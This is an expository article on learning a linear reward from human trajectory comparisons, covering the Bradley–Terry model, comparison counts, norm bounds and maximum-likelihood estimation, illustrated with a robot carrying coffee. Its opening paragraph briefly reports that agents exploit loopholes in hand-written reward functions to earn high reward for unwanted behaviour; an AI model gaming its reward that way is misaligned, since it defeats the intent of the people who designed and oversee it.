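# Learning a Linear Reward from Trajectory Preferences, and How Many Comparisons It Takes

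## Learning from comparisons of trajectories

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by asking a person which of two behaviours is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule written in advance that assigns a number to what the agent does. Writing that rule is hard, and Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that agents often find loopholes in it and collect high reward for behaviour nobody wanted. Comparing two attempts is easier, because the person only has to recognise the better one. In one much-studied version, the hidden reward is a weighted sum of features the designer already knows how to measure. The agent has to work out the weights from the person's answers and then find a good way of behaving. The practical question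 is how many answers the agent needs to do this.

### A robot carrying a cup

A robot arm that must carry a full cup of coffee across a desk, past an open laptop, can be modeled as a Markov decision process. The state at each moment consists of the gripper's position, the cup's tilt and the amount of coffee left. The arm then takes an action, such as a small move in one of six directions. The next state depends partly on chance, since the same move sometimes spills coffee and sometimes doesn't. The transitions are the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. The attempt ends after a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon. The process is called "Markov" because the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action.

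A trajectory τ is the record of one complete attempt, s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H. A policy π is the rule by which the arm picks an action in each state, possibly at random. One policy can produce many trajectories. The distinction matters later because people compare trajectories, while the agent has to choose a policy.

Suppose that every trajectory τ has a reward r(τ), a single number for how good the person finds it. The agent sees neither these rewards nor any averages of them. A fast policy carries the cup straight over the laptop. It arrives cleanly nine times in ten, for a reward of 2, and spills one time in ten, for a reward of −3. Its expected reward J(π), the average over its trajectories, is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. A slow policy goes round the laptop and gets a reward of 1.2 every time, so the fast policy is better by 0.3. But for somebody who gives a spill a reward of −10, the fast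 policy's expected reward is only 0.8, and the slow policy is better.

### The Bradley–Terry model

What the agent does see is answers, and people answer inconsistently. The usual way to describe this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the person prefers the first trajectory with probability

P(τ₁ over τ₂) = σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

When two trajectories have equal rewards, a person is equally likely to choose either. With a reward gap of 0.2, the probability of choosing the higher-reward trajectory is 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)) = 0.550, barely above chance. It rises to 0.731 for a gap of 1 and 0.881 for a gap of 2. The gap between a clean fast carry and a slow one is 0.8, so a person comparing them picks the fast one 69% of the time.

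*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives many reasons for using this curve, and one of the simplest is based on odds. A gap of 1 means odds of e, or 2.72 to 1. Two such gaps in a row add up to a gap of 2, and their odds multiply to 7.39 to 1, which is the same 0.881 probability as before. Requiring odds to multiply in this way along a chain of comparisons leads to the Bradley–Terry model. Other models, such as Thurstone's, which uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic one, usually give very similar fits in practice.

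The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding 5 to every trajectory's reward changes no probabilities, so comparisons can't reveal the absolute level. This doesn't matter here, since the best policy stays the same too. Doubling every reward, however, makes the answers more consistent, so the noise in the answers sets the unit of reward. When two trajectories differ by one unit, a person chooses the better one 73% of the time.

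### What counts as success, and what it costs

The learner receives n labelled pairs of trajectories, each with one bit recording which trajectory the person preferred, and must output a policy. A policy's suboptimality is the expected reward of the best policy minus its own, and a policy is ε-optimal if its suboptimality is at most ε. Because the labels are random, an unlucky run of answers can mislead any method, so the standard requirement is that the learner output an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner may output a policy more than 0.1 worse than the best at most one time in twenty. If the two cup policies were the only ones, a learner that chose the slow one would have failed by this standard.

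Query complexity is the number of labelled comparisons that a method needs to reach this goal. It typically grows like 1/ε². For example, if the rewards of two trajectories differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward is preferred 52.5% of the time. After 400 independent answers, the standard error of the observed share is 2.5 percentage points, as large as the preference's distance from 50%. Halving the reward difference quadruples the number of answers needed for the same relative precision.

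Runs in the environment have a separate budget from comparisons. The agent uses runs to produce trajectories worth showing, to learn the transitions and to practise, and nobody needs to look at most of them. The number of runs also doesn't determine the number of comparisons, because 100 recorded trajectories contain 4,950 possible pairs.

Many of the theorems bound regret, which is the total suboptimality of the policies that the agent runs while it learns. In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2023) study a learner that runs two policies per round, and they define regret as the average shortfall of the two, summed over rounds. If a robot spends 1,000 rounds comparing a policy 0.1 short of the best with one 0.3 short, its regret is 200. Low query complexity can go with high regret. For example, showing the person a deliberate spill next to a careful carry may teach the agent a lot about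 how much spills matter, but the spill adds to the regret without adding to the number of labels. Regret divided by the number of rounds is the expected suboptimality of a policy drawn at random from those the agent ran, so if regret grows like √T over T rounds, this expected suboptimality shrinks like 1/√T.

Labels usually cost more than interactions with the environment. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) counts comparisons and environment steps separately for this reason, since human workers supply the comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues paid contractors, who took three to five seconds over an average question, and asked for feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. They call interactions with the environment "often radically cheaper"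 than interactions with humans, but the figures in their footnote are closer. For an Atari game, a day of computing cost about $25 and 5,000 labels about $36 at the US minimum wage. On a physical arm, where each run takes time and may break something, the interactions could well cost more than the labels.

Query complexity doesn't measure human time either. Christiano and colleagues collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier experiments that showed people whole trajectories, but used less than ten times as much human time because their clips were one to two seconds long.

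### From taste tests to reinforcement learning

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed the model in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley came to it from food tasting, where no instrument measures the quality of interest and tasters do best with a few samples at a time because their senses tire quickly. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, retells a small example from the 1952 paper. Two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. One judge preferred the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, the other in seven of ten. The diets show no clear difference when the answers are pooled, but analyzing the judges separately shows that most of the variation is disagreement between them. Fitting a single hidden reward makes the same assumption as pooling, that there is one set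 of preferences to find.

Kaufmann and colleagues date preference-based reinforcement learning to 2011, when two groups introduced it independently. One of those groups, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, soon published a linear version, *APRIL* (2012). It describes a trajectory by the share of time the agent spends in each cluster of sensor and motor readings, and scores the trajectory by a weighted sum of those shares. On two simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and dosing a cancer drug, APRIL needed about 15 rankings from a simulated expert to match a competing method that started from an expert demonstration. The paper left convergence and the effect of noisy rankings to later work.

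Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) also used a linear score in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, for a two-armed robot doing grocery checkout tasks. Their features included how far an object tilts while the robot moves it, which matters for a cup full of coffee. The user slightly improved the trajectory that the robot proposed, instead of choosing between two of the robot's own. They gave a bound on average regret for this kind of feedback.

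Christiano and colleagues then dropped hand-made features and fitted a neural network to the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model to relate rewards to preferences. With 700 human labels per task, their agents performed nearly as well on simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. They also used 900 labels to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. This work made the approach look practical at scale, but it included no theorem about how many labels are enough.

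Theory was slow to catch up: according to Kaufmann and colleagues, the first guarantee for online learning from trajectory comparisons came from Novoseller and colleagues in 2020. That guarantee is asymptotic, so it describes the limit of very long learning and gives no bound for any finite budget.

### The tabular result and why it led to features

Xu and colleagues gave the first finite bounds on the number of comparisons needed. Their setting is tabular, meaning that there are finitely many states (S) and actions (A), and the learner works out the right action for each state separately. They scale rewards so that the expected total reward lies between 0 and 1.

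The simpler of their two algorithms works backwards from the last step. At each state it treats the available actions as contestants. It tries two of them, follows each with the best policy found so far for the remaining steps, and asks which of the two resulting partial trajectories is better. The answers go to a dueling bandit algorithm, an off-the-shelf procedure for finding the best of several options from noisy pairwise contests. Errors accumulate over H steps, so each state needs an accuracy of about ε/H. A good dueling procedure needs on the order of A/(ε/H)² contests for that, up to a logarithm, and there are S states. Multiply out and the number of comparisons is of order

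H² S A log(S/δ) / ε².

This version requires a simulator that can start from any state. The second algorithm replaces the simulator with an artificial reward for reaching each state in turn, and needs the same order of comparisons. A variant of it reduces the leading term in environment steps by a factor of about H/ε but increases the number of comparisons by a factor of about S/H. The known lower bound on comparisons is of order SA/ε², which leaves a gap of H².

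The result assumes that the better of two policies wins with a probability that exceeds one half by at least a constant times the difference in expected reward. The dueling procedure behind the formula also requires strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if π₁ is better than π₂ and π₂ is better than π₃, then π₁ must beat π₃ at least as reliably as π₁ beats π₂, and at least as reliably as π₂ beats π₃. Pacchiano and colleagues object to this dependence on a special preference structure. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the assumptions fail. One policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and another always earns 0.01. The first has ten times the expected reward, yet a judge who never errs prefers its trajectory only one time in ten. They also prove that with such a judge, three policies can beat one another in a cycle.

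Bradley–Terry noise helps only while rewards are small. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first of these two policies wins 52% of the time, and it should win more than half. If all the rewards are multiplied by 100, it wins 34%. So the assumptions don't follow from the Bradley–Terry model for trajectories, even though they are plausible for comparisons between policies. The problem comes from counting wins. A learner that uses the answers to estimate the reward, and then averages that reward over each policy's trajectories, would rank the two correctly at either scale.

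The more pressing problem is S, the number of states. Even a crude division of the space above the desk into 1,000 gripper positions, with ten levels of tilt at each, gives 10,000 configurations. Xu and colleagues count the states at each step separately, so a horizon of 20 makes 200,000 states. With six actions and ε = 0.1, even the lower bound SA/ε² is 120 million comparisons, ignoring constants. At four seconds each, they would take about 15 years to answer without a break. Doubling the resolution of all four coordinates multiplies the number of comparisons by 16. However, the lower bound is for the worst problem of a given size, in which the states have nothing in common. The states of a cup on a desk have a lot in common, since a spill is bad for the same reason wherever it happens.

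One way to use this is to describe each trajectory by four features, say the coffee spilled, the largest tilt, the closest approach to the laptop and the time taken, and let the reward be a weighted sum of them. There are then four unknown weights instead of an unknown reward for each of 1.2 million state-action pairs, and an answer about one corner of the desk is evidence about all the others. Statisticians used the same idea much earlier. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* describes a version by A. Springall in which the logarithm of each item's strength is linear in known variables. In reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues left settings beyond the tabular one to future work, and *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) has since called linear rewards a "tractable baseline".

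How much the linear reward helps depends on whether the agent already knows the transitions. If it does, the regret bound that Pacchiano and colleagues prove depends on the number of features d and on known limits on the size of the features and weights, but not on the number of states or actions. If it doesn't, the bound depends on those two numbers as well, because the four weights describe only what the person wants, and the agent must also learn how the coffee moves.

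## The linear reward model and its norm bounds

The linear model starts from a feature map φ, a known function that turns a trajectory τ into a list of d numbers. The reward of the trajectory is the inner product of that list with an unknown list of weights, the reward parameter θ*:

r(τ) = ⟨θ*, φ(τ)⟩ = θ*₁φ₁(τ) + … + θ*_d φ_d(τ).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ with probability σ(⟨θ*, x⟩), where x = φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂). This probability depends on the two trajectories only through the difference between their features. The model is logistic regression on x without an intercept.

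### An example with four trajectories

Suppose the designer describes each attempt at carrying the cup by two features, progress across the desk and smoothness of the motion, each scored from 0 to 1. The person's weights are θ* = (2, 1), so progress counts twice as much as smoothness.

| Trajectory | Progress | Smoothness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
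| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Trajectory A reaches the far side quickly but jerkily, B moves beautifully but makes no progress, C neither moves well nor makes progress, and D is a decent compromise between A and B. The person picks A over C 88% of the time, A over B 73% of the time, and A over D only 55% of the time. If the agent has four policies, each of which always produces a different one of these trajectories, the best policy is the one that produces A, and the one that produces D earns 0.2 less reward.

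### From trajectories to policies

Most policies produce more than one trajectory. The policy embedding φ(π) is the average of φ(τ) over the trajectories that policy π produces. Since the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, the expected reward of a policy is linear in its embedding:

J(π) = E[⟨θ*, φ(τ)⟩] = ⟨θ*, φ(π)⟩.

A policy that produces A half the time and B the other half has the embedding (0.5, 0.5) and an expected reward of 1.5, less than that of the policy that always produces D.

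The agent can estimate φ(π) by running the policy, so it needs the person's answers only to estimate θ*. If it uses an estimate θ̂ instead of θ*, its comparison of policies π and π′ has error ⟨θ̂ − θ*, φ(π) − φ(π′)⟩. The estimate therefore needs to be accurate only in the directions in which φ(π) differs among the policies worth considering.

Pacchiano and colleagues also apply the Bradley–Terry formula to policies, defining the probability that π₁ beats π₂ as σ(J(π₁) − J(π₂)). This differs from the probability that a person prefers a trajectory from π₁ to one from π₂. For example, let π₁ produce A or C with equal probability, and let π₂ always produce D. The definition gives π₁ a 31.0% chance of winning. A person who watches one trajectory from each prefers the one from π₁ 34.6% of the time, which is the average of 55.0% (A against D) and 14.2% (C against D). Their algorithm learns from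 labels on trajectories, so it doesn't rely on the two probabilities being equal.

### Features of steps and features of whole trajectories

Much of the theory assumes that features add up over steps, so that φ(τ) = φ(s₁, a₁) + … + φ(s_H, a_H). Each step then has its own reward ⟨θ*, φ(s, a)⟩, so once the agent has estimated the weights θ*, it can use any standard reinforcement learning method. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) use a discounted sum, in which each step's features count γ times as much as those of the step before, for some γ below 1. Their trajectories are infinite, but they note that in practice one can cut them off at a length that changes the values by at most ε.

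Pacchiano and colleagues assume only that each whole trajectory has a feature vector, so a feature need not be a sum over steps. Of the four cup features suggested earlier, the coffee spilled and the time taken are such sums, but the largest tilt and the closest approach to the laptop are not.

With features like these, the best policy may depend on history. Suppose the person dislikes a large maximum tilt. If the arm has already tilted the cup by 20 degrees, tilting it by 20 degrees again doesn't lower the reward further, so the arm should make a quick, tilted move. If the arm has kept the cup level so far, the same move from the same state lowers the reward. A policy that depends only on the current state treats the two cases alike.

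Pacchiano and colleagues therefore measure the learner against the best history-dependent policy. With six actions and 20 steps, about 600 trillion sequences of actions can precede the last step, and the policy may respond differently to each. Part of their proof shows that the policies that could be optimal under some linear score vary far less than this number suggests. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (2021) and *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) also allow whole-trajectory features and history-dependent policies, although their learners receive a grade for each trajectory instead of comparisons. In a small problem, the designer could remove the dependence on history by adding the largest tilt so far to the state, but this enlarges the state space.

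### Where the features come from

In robotics, designers usually build the features by hand. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) describes simulated driving by the distance to the closest lane, the speed, the heading and the distance to the other car. For a robot that tosses an object, it uses the object's maximum altitude, maximum horizontal range, total rotation and final distance to the closest basket. Several of these features depend on the trajectory's history and aren't sums over steps. This causes no trouble because the simulations are deterministic, so the starting state and the list of actions fix the trajectory, and the agent can choose the whole list in advance. Good features are hard to choose, so *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) uses the comparisons to train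 a neural network that supplies an extra feature.

At the other extreme, the designer can use one-hot encoding, which gives every state-action pair its own feature, equal to 1 if the agent is in that state and takes that action and 0 otherwise. The weight on each feature is then the reward of that pair, so the linear model includes the tabular one as a special case, as Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Assuming linearity doesn't restrict the reward in this case, but it also doesn't reduce the number of unknown weights, which for the desk is still 1.2 million.

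For language models, the trajectory is a prompt with a response, and φ is usually the vector in the network's last hidden layer. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, get φ by removing the last layer of a pretrained model, and treat φ as fixed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) and *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) both describe a linear layer on top of such a vector as the usual design for a reward model.

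The theorems for linear rewards directly cover only a frozen network with a linear layer on top, and actual reward models often differ from this. *CRISP* (2026) put a linear layer on two Qwen3 language models but trained the rest of the network along with it, so the features changed while the weights were being learned. *OR Else* (2026) froze the language model but added a small nonlinear network with about a million weights, so the reward wasn't linear in the fixed features. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that reward training for InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, can also change φ.

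### What the two bounds do

The theorems assume that ‖φ(τ)‖ ≤ L for every trajectory τ and that ‖θ*‖ ≤ B. The designer can check L because φ is known, but has to guess B because the person's θ* is unknown. A policy embedding φ(π) is an average of trajectory features, and an average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them, so ‖φ(π)‖ ≤ L too. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* uses the same argument for an agent that can't see its state and averages the features over the states it might be in.

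In the example, take L = 1 and B = 5. (The bound B is unrelated to trajectory B.) The true parameter has length √5, about 2.24, so this B is larger than necessary. A bound that is too low would be worse, because it would exclude the true parameter, as B = 2 would here.

The bounds limit how far apart the rewards of two trajectories can be. Their features differ by a vector of length at most 2L, and an inner product is never larger than the product of the lengths, so their rewards differ by at most 2LB. In the example this limit is 10, and at a difference of 10 the person would choose the better trajectory 99.995% of the time. The largest actual difference is 2, between A and C. Knowing the exact length of θ* would lower the limit to 4.47. Also using the largest distance between any two of these trajectories, which is √2 (between A and B), would lower it to 3.16. This is still above 2 because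 the feature difference between A and B doesn't point in the direction of θ*.

A bound on the weights also keeps the estimate finite. Suppose the agent asks the person to compare A and C ten times and the person chooses A every time, which happens 28% of the time. Each of those answers has a probability of 0.881 if the weight on progress is 2, 0.993 if it is 5, and almost 1 if it is 50. Larger weights always fit these answers better, so without a bound there is no best estimate. With B = 5, the best estimate is (5, 0).

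The bounds L and B also determine the curvature constant κ, the largest value of 1/σ′(x) over the allowed reward differences, which appears in the theorems on how many comparisons are enough. Only the product LB affects κ. Multiplying every feature by 100 and dividing every weight by 100 leaves all the rewards unchanged, so the features can be scaled to L = 1 as long as the weights are rescaled to match.

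### Converting the bounds between papers

The papers use the same letters for different quantities. Pacchiano and colleagues bound the features of a whole trajectory, whereas the other three groups bound the features of a single step. If the features of each step are bounded by R, the resulting bound for the trajectory depends on how the steps are combined.

If φ(τ) is the sum of the step features, its length can reach HR, which happens when every step has the same feature vector of length R. Zhan and colleagues instead stack the step features into one vector with Hd entries, so that each step can have its own weights. The squared lengths of the step features then add up, so the stacked vector's length is at most √(HR²) = R√H. For four features and 20 steps, stacking lowers the limit from 20R to about 4.5R but raises the number of weights to learn from four to 80. If each step's weights have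 length at most B, the largest possible trajectory reward is HRB in both models, because the stacked parameter can be √H times as long as the weights of one step.

In the table, the last three columns give the whole-trajectory quantities L, B and 2LB in each paper's own letters.

| Paper | Its bound on features | Its bound on weights | L | B | 2LB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | B, whole trajectory | W | B | W | 2BW |
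| Zhu and colleagues | L, each step, summed | B | HL | B | 2HLB |
| Zhan and colleagues | R, each step, stacked | B, each step | √H R | √H B | 2HRB |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | L, each step, discounted sum | B | L/(1−γ) | B | 2LB/(1−γ) |

With γ = 0.95, the factor 1/(1−γ) is 20, so a discounted sum has the same bound as a plain sum over 20 steps. Zhan and colleagues also assume that every trajectory's reward lies between 0 and a known cap r_max. The rewards of two trajectories then differ by at most r_max, which may be far less than 2HRB.

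The papers are also inconsistent about the range of reward differences used to define κ. Pacchiano and colleagues use the bound L on the length of a feature vector, although the difference between two such vectors can be twice as long. In Zhu and colleagues' result for single-step comparisons, the lemma has LB where the proof has 2LB. Zhan and colleagues define κ over differences up to r_max but give the formula for 2r_max. Because κ is exponential in this range, doubling it roughly squares κ. This changes the numerical values of the bounds, but not how the number of comparisons grows with d or 1/ε.

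### What comparisons can't reveal

Even unlimited answers can leave part of θ* unknown, because each answer depends only on the difference between two options' features. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two options whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so the answers don't depend on the first weight. Not knowing that weight doesn't affect the agent's choice if the first feature is the same for everything the agent could do.

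If each option has its own one-hot feature, adding 1 to every weight raises every reward by 1, which doesn't affect comparisons. Zhu and colleagues rule out such shifts by requiring the weights to sum to zero. This works for one-hot features but not for features in general. In the example, it would exclude the true parameter (2, 1) and allow only parameters of the form (t, −t), which would make D worth no more than C. The example doesn't need this requirement, because comparing A with C and B with C determines both weights.

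It's more dangerous if the comparisons miss a direction in which the policies do differ. Suppose the agent compares only A and B. It then learns only that the weight on progress is 1 higher than the weight on smoothness. The parameter (3.5, 2.5) fits the answers as well as the true parameter (2, 1), and its length of 4.3 is within the bound. But it gives D a reward of 3.6 and A only 3.5, so the agent might choose D over A. Comparing D with C would help tell the two parameters apart, because the person would choose D 97% of the time under (3.5, 2.5) and 86% of the time under (2, 1).

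*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a case of this that can come up in practice. If all the compared clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change any answer. But if attempts can end at different times, it can change which policy is best. A 10-step carry with total reward 2 beats a 20-step carry with total reward 1.2, but adding 0.1 per step raises the totals to 3 and 3.2, so the longer carry wins. Duration is then a feature that differs between policies but never within a compared pair. A fixed horizon H prevents this by making all attempts the same length.

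Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what remains unknown when each transition can have its own reward, unrestricted by features. They assume unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole trajectories. These comparisons can't determine the rewards of transitions the agent can never reach. They also can't detect potential shaping by a function Φ of the state that has the same value in every starting state. Such shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step from s to s′. Along a trajectory these terms cancel except at the start, so every trajectory's reward shifts by the same amount. Neither ambiguity affects which policy is best if the environment stays the same.

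This result depends on the person making mistakes. A judge who never errs reveals only the order of the trajectories. In the earlier example of the fast and slow policies, such a judge would rank a clean fast carry above a slow one, and a slow one above a spill, whether a spill was worth −3 or −10. Yet the fast policy is better if a spill is worth −3, and the slow policy is better if it is worth −10. A Bradley–Terry judge would prefer the slow carry to the spill 98.5% of the time in the first case and practically always in the second, so enough answers would distinguish the two values.

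With linear rewards, a judge who makes no errors can still reveal the direction of θ* if the trajectories are varied enough, but never its length, because θ* and 2θ* rank the trajectories the same way. Biyik and colleagues therefore cap the length of the weights at 1. If the answers are noisy, the cap affects the predictions. Scaling the parameter (2, 1) down to length 1 gives about (0.89, 0.45), which predicts that the person picks A over C 71% of the time instead of 88%, although the ranking of policies stays the same.

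Noisy answers do reveal the length of θ*, measured in a unit set by the noise. Some versions of the model make this unit explicit by dividing every reward by a temperature, which is higher for less consistent people. Weights of (4, 2) at a temperature of 2 produce the same answer probabilities as weights of (2, 1) at a temperature of 1, so Zhu and colleagues set the temperature to 1. Under this convention, a more consistent person has a longer θ*, and B must be large enough to allow for this.

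## Estimating the reward parameter by maximum likelihood

Once the person has answered n comparisons, the standard estimate of θ* is the parameter that makes those answers most probable. Let xᵢ be the features of the first trajectory in pair i minus those of the second, and let yᵢ be 1 if the person preferred the first and 0 if not. The log-likelihood of a candidate θ is

ℓ(θ) = ∑ᵢ [yᵢ log σ(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩) + (1 − yᵢ) log σ(−⟨θ, xᵢ⟩)].

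This is the usual objective of logistic regression. Its gradient is

∇ℓ(θ) = ∑ᵢ (yᵢ − σ(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩)) xᵢ.

Each comparison contributes its feature difference, multiplied by the gap between the answer and the predicted probability, to the gradient of the log-likelihood. These contributions sum to zero at the maximum-likelihood θ.

Suppose the person from the four-trajectory example compares three pairs 100 times each.

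| Pair | Feature difference | Wins for the first | Wins predicted by the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | (1, 0) | 90 | 87.5 |
| B and C | (0, 1) | 70 | 72.5 |
| A and B | (1, −1) | 70 | 72.5 |

The first two rows alone would give weights of 2.20 and 0.85. Those weights predict 79 wins for A over B, but A won only 70 times, so the estimate from all 300 answers is a compromise, θ̂ = (1.94, 0.97). Compared with the predictions of θ̂, A won 2.5 more times against C and 2.5 fewer times against B, and these differences cancel for the weight on progress.

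The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is

∇²ℓ(θ) = −∑ᵢ σ′(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩) xᵢxᵢᵀ, where σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)).

No term of the Hessian ∇²ℓ is positive in any direction, so ℓ is concave and any local maximum an algorithm finds is also a global maximum. The usual standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal entries of the inverse of −∇²ℓ(θ̂), which here are 0.22 for progress and 0.19 for smoothness. The errors in the two weights partly cancel when the agent compares A with D, the two best policies. It estimates A's advantage as 0.19, close to the true 0.2, but with a standard error of 0.10, so 300 answers still leave some doubt about which policy is better.

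### Why the search stays inside a ball

Without a limit on the weights, the estimate can be infinite, as it was for the person who chose A over C ten times out of ten. This happens whenever some θ predicts the winner of every comparison. Statisticians call such data separable. If there are no more comparisons than features, and the feature differences are linearly independent, every set of answers is separable. For example, a linear reward on top of a language model with 2,048 hidden features could perfectly fit 2,000 comparisons whose winners were decided by coin flips.

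The theorems therefore use the estimate that maximises ℓ over the ball ‖θ‖ ≤ B. The ball is convex, so the problem stays convex, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that standard routines such as L-BFGS solve it efficiently. When the data are separable, the constrained estimate has length B, so its length reflects the designer's guess and not how consistently the person answered. With enough mixed answers, the bound often makes no difference. In the 300-answer example, θ̂ has length 2.17, well below B = 5.

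### The curvature constant

The ball also keeps the log-likelihood from becoming too flat, which would increase the number of labels needed to estimate a reward gap accurately. Suppose the agent estimates the gap Δ between two trajectories by showing the same pair n times. The standard error is about 1/√(nσ′(Δ)), so a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100/σ′(Δ) labels.

| Gap Δ | Chance of choosing the worse trajectory | 1/σ′(Δ) | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
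|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 400 |
| 1 | 27% | 5.09 | 509 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 150 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 22,028 | 2.2 million |

When the gap is large, the estimate depends on the rare occasions when the person picks the worse trajectory. In the last two rows, the number of labels is roughly the number needed to collect 100 such mistakes. A count of 100 has a relative error of about 10%, and changing the mistake rate by 10% moves the estimated gap by 0.1. If the person could instead state the gap as a number, with noise of standard deviation 1, 100 statements would give the same precision at any Δ.

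Finding out which trajectory is better is much easier than estimating the size of the gap, and at Δ = 10 one answer is nearly always enough. But the size matters when a policy's outcomes vary, as they do for the fast policy, which occasionally spills.

The curvature constant κ is 1/σ′ at the largest gap that the norm bounds allow, 2LB. Since 1/σ′(z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z),

κ = 2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB).

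With L = 1 and B = 5, this is the 22,028 in the last row. The largest actual gap among the four trajectories is only 2, which gives 1/σ′ = 9.5, but the agent doesn't know this gap in advance.

In terms of the Hessian, κ compares the curvature of the log-likelihood with the data matrix V = x₁x₁ᵀ + … + x_n x_nᵀ. For every θ in the ball and every direction v,

−vᵀ∇²ℓ(θ)v ≥ vᵀVv / κ.

So if the compared pairs differ along v, the log-likelihood must curve in that direction, though perhaps only slightly.

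### How far the estimate can be from the truth

Zhu and colleagues measure the error in the norm that the data matrix defines, ‖v‖_V = √(vᵀVv), after adding λI to V so that it has an inverse. Their bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. They state it for the covariance V/n, and multiplying through by √n gives

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_V ≤ C √(κ²(d + log(1/δ)) + λB²),

where C is an unspecified constant. Leaving λ aside, ‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_V / n is the mean squared error of the estimated reward gaps over the compared pairs. The typical error on those gaps is therefore at most of order κ√(d/n). For the same error, twice as many features take about twice as many labels. The bound for trajectories has the same form, with 2HLB in the exponent of κ if L limits the features of a single step.

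The proof starts with the gradient at the true parameter, ∇ℓ(θ*), where each term is xᵢ times a random error with mean zero. It uses the norm defined by V⁻¹, which scales each direction according to how much data it has. In this norm, the gradient's expected squared length is at most d/4, whichever pairs the person compares. A concentration inequality shows that the squared length exceeds a multiple of d + log(1/δ) with probability at most δ.

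Curvature turns this into a limit on the error e = θ̂ − θ*. Since θ̂ has the highest likelihood in the ball, and θ* is also in the ball, moving from θ* to θ̂ can't lower the log-likelihood. The slope at θ* contributes ⟨∇ℓ(θ*), e⟩ to this change, and the curvature takes away at least ‖e‖²_V / (2κ). Therefore

‖e‖²_V / (2κ) ≤ ⟨∇ℓ(θ*), e⟩ ≤ ‖∇ℓ(θ*)‖_{V⁻¹} ‖e‖_V.

Dividing by ‖e‖_V gives ‖e‖_V ≤ 2κ‖∇ℓ(θ*)‖_{V⁻¹}, which is of order κ√(d + log(1/δ)). The extra term λB² makes up for adding λI.

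### Small errors only where there were comparisons

The same bound defines a confidence ellipsoid, the set of all parameters within that V-distance of θ̂. It contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ. It is narrow in directions along which many compared pairs differ and wide in the others.

Suppose the person compares A with B 1,000 times, but D with C only 10 times. The answers about A and B measure the difference between the two weights, and the answers about D and C measure their sum. The ellipse is about 17 times as long in the direction of the sum as in the direction of the difference.

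For two policies whose embeddings differ by z, the error in their estimated reward difference is at most ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_V ‖z‖_{V⁻¹}. For A and D, z = (0.4, −0.6) points mostly along the well-measured difference direction, but 92% of ‖z‖²_{V⁻¹} comes from the badly measured sum direction. An agent that can't ask more questions can guard against this error by scoring each policy pessimistically, using its lowest value over the parameters in the ellipsoid.

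The original form of Zhu and colleagues' bound adds λI to the average V/n, not to the sum V, so the bound does not shrink to zero as n grows if λ stays fixed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but Zhu and colleagues suggest reducing λ in proportion to 1/n, which removes the problem. They also allow λ = 0 when the covariance is invertible. The linear bound of Chen and colleagues is still useful because its constants are explicit. It requires the smallest eigenvalue of V/n to be positive, so it gives no guarantee if the comparisons don't cover every direction.

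### Which exponent is right

κ is wrong in the statements of Zhu and colleagues' paper but correct in the proofs. The single-step lemma (Lemma 3.1) is missing a factor of 2 in the exponent, which gives 150 instead of 22,028 when LB = 5.

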